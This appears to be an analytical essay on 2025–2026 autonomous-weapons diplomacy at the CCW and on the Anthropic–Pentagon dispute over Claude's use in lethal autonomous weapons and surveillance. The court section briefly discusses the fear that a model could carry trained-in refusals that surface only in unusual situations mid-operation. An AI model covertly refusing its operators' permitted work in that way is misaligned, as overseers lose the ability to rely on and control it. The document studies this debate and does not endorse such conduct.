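The phrase "meaningful human control" attracted wide support partly because it left much undefined. According to *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, people disagree about whether it should apply to the weapon as a whole, to its selection and engagement of targets, or to each attack. An officer who can switch off a swarm of drones controls the weapon as a whole, but may not control which of ten trucks it hits first. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote the Estonian and Finnish delegations, who emphasised the last interaction between a person and the weapon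 before it uses force. That interaction is the launch if a munition then searches for hours out of radio contact.

States found it easier to agree on responsibility than on control. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that at the previous Review Conference, in 2021, states only acknowledged principles from 2019, under which people remain responsible for the use of these weapons at all times. A government can accept that principle without promising that people will control the weapons, since it can hold a commander responsible for releasing a weapon she could not then direct.

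### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

In 2024 the expert group began working from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. By May 2025 the draft contained the term "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors the talks, lists questions that delegates had to consider. One was whether the term reflects that people may sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for example before the weapon selects a target.

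"Meaningful" sets a standard that every use of a weapon must meet, although nobody has defined it, while "context-appropriate" lets the standard vary with the setting, much as "appropriate" does in the Pentagon's directive. Campaigners noticed the difference, and a side event listed by UNODA in September 2026 had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

The December 2025 draft compensated for this with a fairly specific list of measures. States should ensure that a person assesses the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations". They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly, including through learning, without a person's involvement. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to disable or destroy itself. The draft used "should"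 and not "must", so these were recommendations, but a commander could have worked from them.

### Why "control" moved to the front

Robert in den Bosch proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement" at the group's last session. Israel welcomed the change. Its delegate said the original phrase, read as a single concept, could suggest that people must control the weapon continuously while it operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon.

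Britain added that people apply only some of the controls on a weapon. A software boundary, for example, would keep a munition inside its search area without anyone having to act when it reached the edge. But Britain argued that people must still exercise the judgement that the law requires.

Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" in front of it might be read to mean that a machine could control itself. Norway was also sceptical of the reversal and described the existing phrase, "human judgement and control", as "already a major concession". Both would discuss the new order if the following sentence made the human role clear, so that sentence became the main point of dispute.

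In the chair's draft at that stage, people could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects of the attack that it would comply with IHL. Pakistan warned that a state could fully satisfy this requirement by making the determination in good faith before launch, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway, building on an Irish proposal, wanted people to "retain the capacity to give effect to such judgments", including when circumstances change. Israel wanted to delete the determination requirement, arguing that IHL requires a lawful result but does not require a human to determine lawfulness for each use.

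Suppose the loitering munition is twenty minutes into its forty-minute search over the valley when the commander learns that hundreds of villagers are on their way home.

| Proposed wording | When the commander meets the requirement |
|---|---|
| Israel's | The munition's attacks turn out to be lawful, whether or not she made a determination for this use. |
| The chair's, as Pakistan read it | Before launch, she determined from the effects she anticipated that the attack would be lawful. |
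| Norway's | She made that judgement and can also act on a new one, for example by recalling the munition. |

Whichever of the three wordings applied, Article 57 might well require her to recall the munition if she could. The wordings differ mainly on whether she may launch a munition that she cannot recall.

Singapore thought that requiring people to be able to act throughout the operation would contradict the idea of autonomy, and would be impossible in air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds. Norway replied that it was not asking for constant control, only that people be able to apply a judgement at the moment the law requires it. This works well for air defence, because a crew can decide beforehand what the guns may fire at and switch them off when an airliner is due. Norway's condition would be much more restrictive for a munition that searches for targets for hours while its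 radio link is jammed.

The two sides were closer than their argument over word order suggests. Norway and Pakistan accepted that a person need not control the weapon constantly. The ICRC, which wants much stricter limits than Israel does, agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. It said the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack.

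### What states removed from the text

The group's final report is dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch notes that the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. A UN transcript shows that In den Bosch had asked delegates to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The table shows what had happened to each provision of the December draft by September.

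| Subject | December 2025 draft | Change by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed. | The phrase became "control and human judgement". |
| Applicable law | Use must comply with international law, in particular IHL. | The text now refers to the law that applies in armed conflict. |
| Ethics | People should give due regard to ethical considerations. | States removed this. |
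| Manufacture and transfer | States shall not make, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot comply with IHL, with narrow exceptions. | The chair deleted this on 3 September. |
| Design and development | Designers and developers must take the rules into account. | States removed references to design and development. |
| Predictability and explainability | The draft did not use these terms. | The July draft required both, and states removed them in September. |

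Human Rights Watch calls the result "significantly watered down" and says that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes to widely supported provisions.

Apart from the Martens clause, which refers to humanity and conscience, the December draft mentioned ethics only in the phrase about ethical considerations. Israel had complained that combining legal and ethical assessment with the chain of command in one provision was confusing. Without the phrase, the provision requires a commander to consider only whether an attack is lawful, whereas the Rangers who spared the girl with the goats considered more than that.

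The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) records that the July draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. On 3 September the chair revised the paragraph, acknowledging that some delegations did not regard these as agreed terms under international humanitarian law. According to the United Nations transcript, Chile complained that afternoon that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three. None of the four requirements remained in the text when the group adopted the report.

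According to in den Bosch's later summary, the remaining requirement is that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. That covers much of what a commander needs before launch but would help investigators less. They might know that a munition usually attacks armoured vehicles and still be unable to establish why it struck a particular pickup. A requirement for explainability would have addressed that, at least on paper.

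In the United Nations transcript of 3 September, In den Bosch explained that he deleted the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the deletion. In den Bosch suggested that the paragraph could return if states negotiate an instrument.

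Human Rights Watch may overstate one of the changes. It says that the text now covers only IHL, but in den Bosch describes it as covering "international law applicable in armed conflict". Norway understood similar wording from the United States to include human rights law wherever that law applies in war. On that reading, the text has narrowed less than Human Rights Watch suggests, though it still would not cover police use of such weapons in peacetime.

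### What the wording asks of a commander

The agreed text requires control and human judgement so that an attack complies with the law. Before launching the weapon, a commander therefore needs good reason to think its use will be lawful, which means understanding what it is likely to do where it will be used. The commander does not have to approve each strike or consider the particular person it will kill. The drafts also prohibited using a weapon whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as international humanitarian law requires.

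Most of the practical limits are left to each government. The ICRC pointed out that the measures under discussion set no maximum area or search time. It considered the measures a minimum for every autonomous weapon. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, and Israel wanted to present them as tools for use "where appropriate". Norway praised the chair's introduction to the list because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That helped states agree, but it also means that one state could forbid its forces to release a munition to search for six hours while another allowed it, and both could claim to follow the text.

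Governments also decide whether to aim autonomous weapons at people. The July draft did not prohibit this, and in November the ICRC was still asking states to prohibit it.

### Existing law or new limits

At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia said that it saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions or bans. According to the United Nations transcript, it expects autonomous weapons to have large advantages, including in complying with international humanitarian law. Russia also described human control as important but wanted each state to choose its form and method, so it can endorse the phrase "human control", which campaigners fought for, without changing anything its forces do.

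The United States has been more willing to accept a written text. In 2021 it preferred a non-binding one, which it said would clarify what the law requires and encourage responsible behaviour. In September 2026 it wanted the report to state legal principles accurately and to make clear which statements were not law. This was a fair demand, because states belong to different treaties and a careless summary could seem to bind them to rules they never accepted. But a text that describes only the law states already agree on cannot settle the disputed cases.

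Türkiye was the most explicit, stating for the record hours before adoption that "control and human judgement" creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL. It added that "must" in the text binds each state only as far as that state's own obligations go, and that Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It also opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

Türkiye is right on the narrow legal point. The report is not a treaty, and France and Portugal, which both supported it, said so too. Türkiye's statement will matter more if states later copy the phrase into a binding protocol, because Türkiye could cite the statement as evidence that the words were never meant to add anything.

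Austria wants a protocol because it fears "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that would undermine the law. The September debate supports this concern, because delegations that all said they accepted IHL could not agree on whether it requires a human to determine that an attack is lawful. Austria also complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. It argued that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the issues the group had left open.

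### The votes of October and November 2026

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states made a joint statement in favour. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) calls the statement one of the session's highlights. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states in favour. A month later, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties.

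In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling on states to negotiate an instrument. The ICRC says 163 states made that call, in a statement quoted by Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Every UN member can vote in the committee, and resolutions need only a majority to pass, but they are not binding. Supporting a general call for talks was probably easier for some governments than accepting particular limits on their own forces would be.

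The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

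The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Over the next two years, the expert group is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible.

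The new mandate goes further than the previous one, which required only "elements of an instrument". But states can fulfil it with a political declaration, and any of the three opponents can prevent a stronger outcome. Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines. A campaigner suggested this after the 2021 conference failed. Russia says that discussing the weapons in another forum would be counterproductive. In a separate treaty, willing states could restore the reference to ethics and ban weapons that target people, but the states whose armed forces are most likely to use such weapons could decline to join.

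## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

While diplomats in Geneva debated how much human judgement to require in autonomous weapons, the American AI company Anthropic tried to set a limit by contract. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, its family of large language models, since 2024. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared the company a risk to national security. The dispute began with a claim about what the models could reliably do, but it soon became a disagreement about who may decide whether a machine is fit to kill people.

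### What Anthropic refused

Before the dispute, Anthropic's policy for defence customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two exclusions.

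Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). On surveillance, he argued that AI can combine scattered, individually harmless records into a complete picture of someone's life, and that the law does not yet adequately address this. Better software would make the problem worse because it would combine those records more effectively.

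His main argument about weapons was that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", though he also wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

Amodei's claim that AI models are not reliable enough could stop being true with the next model, so it differs from the view that only someone who understands killing may decide to kill. Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) filed a brief on Anthropic's side, but a person could support Anthropic's refusal without sharing its main reason, which is reliability. Someone who does share that reason could still welcome autonomous weapons later, if models become reliable enough.

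Some of Anthropic's other reasons depend less on reliability. Amodei wrote that without proper oversight, the weapons could not be trusted to show the "critical judgment" of professional troops. He may have meant that engineers could eventually build this judgement into the weapons, or that people would always have to provide it. In a January essay, he had also warned about democratic governments abusing AI. Even a weapon that never misidentified anyone would be dangerous if an official wanted to use it against protesters.

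The restriction also did not stop the Pentagon from using Claude for operational planning, which Amodei listed among the model's existing uses. An officer could therefore still act on Claude's proposals without properly checking them.

### The Pentagon's reply

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon held that the law and the elected government, not a supplier, should set the limits on what its forces do. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department, who wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

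This argument is serious because voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but cannot remove Amodei. Someone who approves of Anthropic's limits might also strongly object to another company's. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter important technology can endanger an operation without intending sabotage.

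However, "all lawful uses" could include a fully autonomous weapon, whatever the department intended in February, because Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Congress requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and to report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the United States approves and deploys. If the department really had no interest in fully autonomous weapons, Anthropic's restriction would have made little difference to it at the time, though it might have encouraged other suppliers to demand limits of their own.

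In emails quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the two sides addressed different questions. On 15 January Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, that the proposed limits came from understanding "how these particular models behave", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the department conducts operations. In one of his emails, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Claude would be no better at recognising a surrender if Anthropic trusted the department's intentions. Anthropic's better knowledge of Claude also would not establish that the company should have the final say.

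They also disagreed about whether Anthropic wanted a part in live operations. Michael said that at a meeting in December, its leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. In his later memo justifying action against Anthropic, he described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the district court's order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies. Amodei said the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

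Anthropic was probably trying to be flexible when it offered to consider exceptions, but the offer gave the Pentagon its best example of a company deciding something in the middle of a fight. With a flat ban, officers would have had no reason to call Anthropic, but with case-by-case exceptions, an officer under missile attack would have to wait for the company to call back, and there is no time for that.

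### What other companies accepted

On 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and told him that the department had many other suppliers, and that none of them had raised Anthropic's concerns or would "hold any veto power" over the department.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon three days later, as the department was breaking with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater", though he was judging a rival's contract. A technical safeguard could in principle restrict a model more firmly than a promise does. Anthropic's own restriction was only a promise by the Pentagon, and the company could neither enforce it technically nor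 see how the Pentagon was using Claude.

Accepting "any lawful use" does not show that a company's model can choose targets safely, because the provision leaves that decision to the customer. Not everyone at these companies sided with the Pentagon. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage debate among the people best placed to foresee catastrophic misuse.

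### The designation and two court rulings

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was dangerous and the second implied it was essential.

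Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
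|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who might create the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate how a product works |
| Whether a bad motive is necessary | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused the contract term |
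| Outcome | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation upheld |

Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI supplier but ruled that it had broken the law by retaliating against Anthropic's speech, denying the company a fair process and calling it a saboteur without evidence. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

In the other case, two of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found for the Pentagon. An Associated Press report, Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), quotes their view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority counted Anthropic's deliberate training of Claude to refuse some tasks as manipulating how Claude works. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*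 (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was concerned with deceptive interference, not with a company openly enforcing known restrictions.

The majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling. The different wording of the two laws explains how one designation could fall while the other stood, but not why the courts disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit had already decided in April, when it declined to suspend the designation, that Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses had prompted the designation. Lin cited a government filing suggesting that the Pentagon would have punished Anthropic even if the company had accepted the terms, because the Pentagon would still have feared hidden changes to the model.

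The courts also focused on different technical risks. Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it, which answers the fear that someone at the company could switch it off during a battle. The appeals court's concern was closer to a refusal that Anthropic had trained into the model beforehand, which would need no remote access. The Pentagon tests each model before using it and would probably find the obvious refusals, but it might miss one that appeared only in an unusual situation.

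The appeal ruling allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

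Neither court decided whether Claude was fit to select targets. The appeals court said that a constrained model might shut down during an important operation and that an unconstrained one might "hallucinate" targets. It held that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". The decision is therefore theirs, at least under this law and unless the full court disagrees, but they could still approve a weapon that does not work.

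### What a test could have settled

The two sides hardly argued about how reliable Claude was. Amodei's statement gave no error rate and no figure that would have changed his mind. Hegseth did not claim that Claude was ready to select targets, and even called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Michael's memo was about whether the company might disable or alter Claude, not whether Claude could tell combatants from civilians. Amodei was probably right that the models of early 2026 were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, since even the leading ones did much worse in tests when reports contradicted each other.

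A trial could have measured both of the dangers that the appeals court described, because each is a kind of error. Suppose that Claude, running as part of a complete weapon, faces 5,000 scenes with a lawful target and 5,000 with someone it must spare. Experienced operators face the same scenes. These results are invented:

| | Claude | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on people it or they should have spared | 10 | 20 |
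| Failures to attack a lawful target when ordered to | 250 | 100 |

If both sides trusted these figures, they would no longer disagree about the facts of those scenes, but they could still disagree about whether the weapon was good enough. The Pentagon might reject it because the extra 150 failures could get soldiers killed. Anthropic might think ten wrongful attacks were too many, or accept them because people made twice as many. The two sides would have needed to agree beforehand on how many errors of each kind to allow, so that neither could choose its standard after seeing the score.

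Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon could easily have run a convincing trial of Claude alone. Anthropic knew how it had trained Claude but could not see the Pentagon's prompts. The Pentagon knew the missions and already compared models' responses with people's before deployment, but it wanted to use Claude, which gave it an interest in the result. An outside evaluator with access to both organizations' information could have helped, though each new version of Claude would have needed a new trial.

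Even perfect results would not have settled whether a supplier may apply a stricter standard than its customer. Declining to sell something for a dangerous purpose is different from controlling how a customer fights. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have left it free to find a model for such weapons elsewhere. A refusal comes closer to a veto when no other supplier can do the work, or when the product is so embedded that removing it would disrupt operations. Hegseth's remark about his many other suppliers weakens the claim that Anthropic had a veto, although the Pentagon allowed itself six months to replace Claude.

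Even with good results, some people would still have objected to any machine choosing whom to kill, and a government could still have turned a reliable weapon on its own citizens. If a later version of Claude passed the trial, Amodei would lose his main stated reason for refusing, and Anthropic would have to decide whether the fear of abuse was reason enough to keep refusing.
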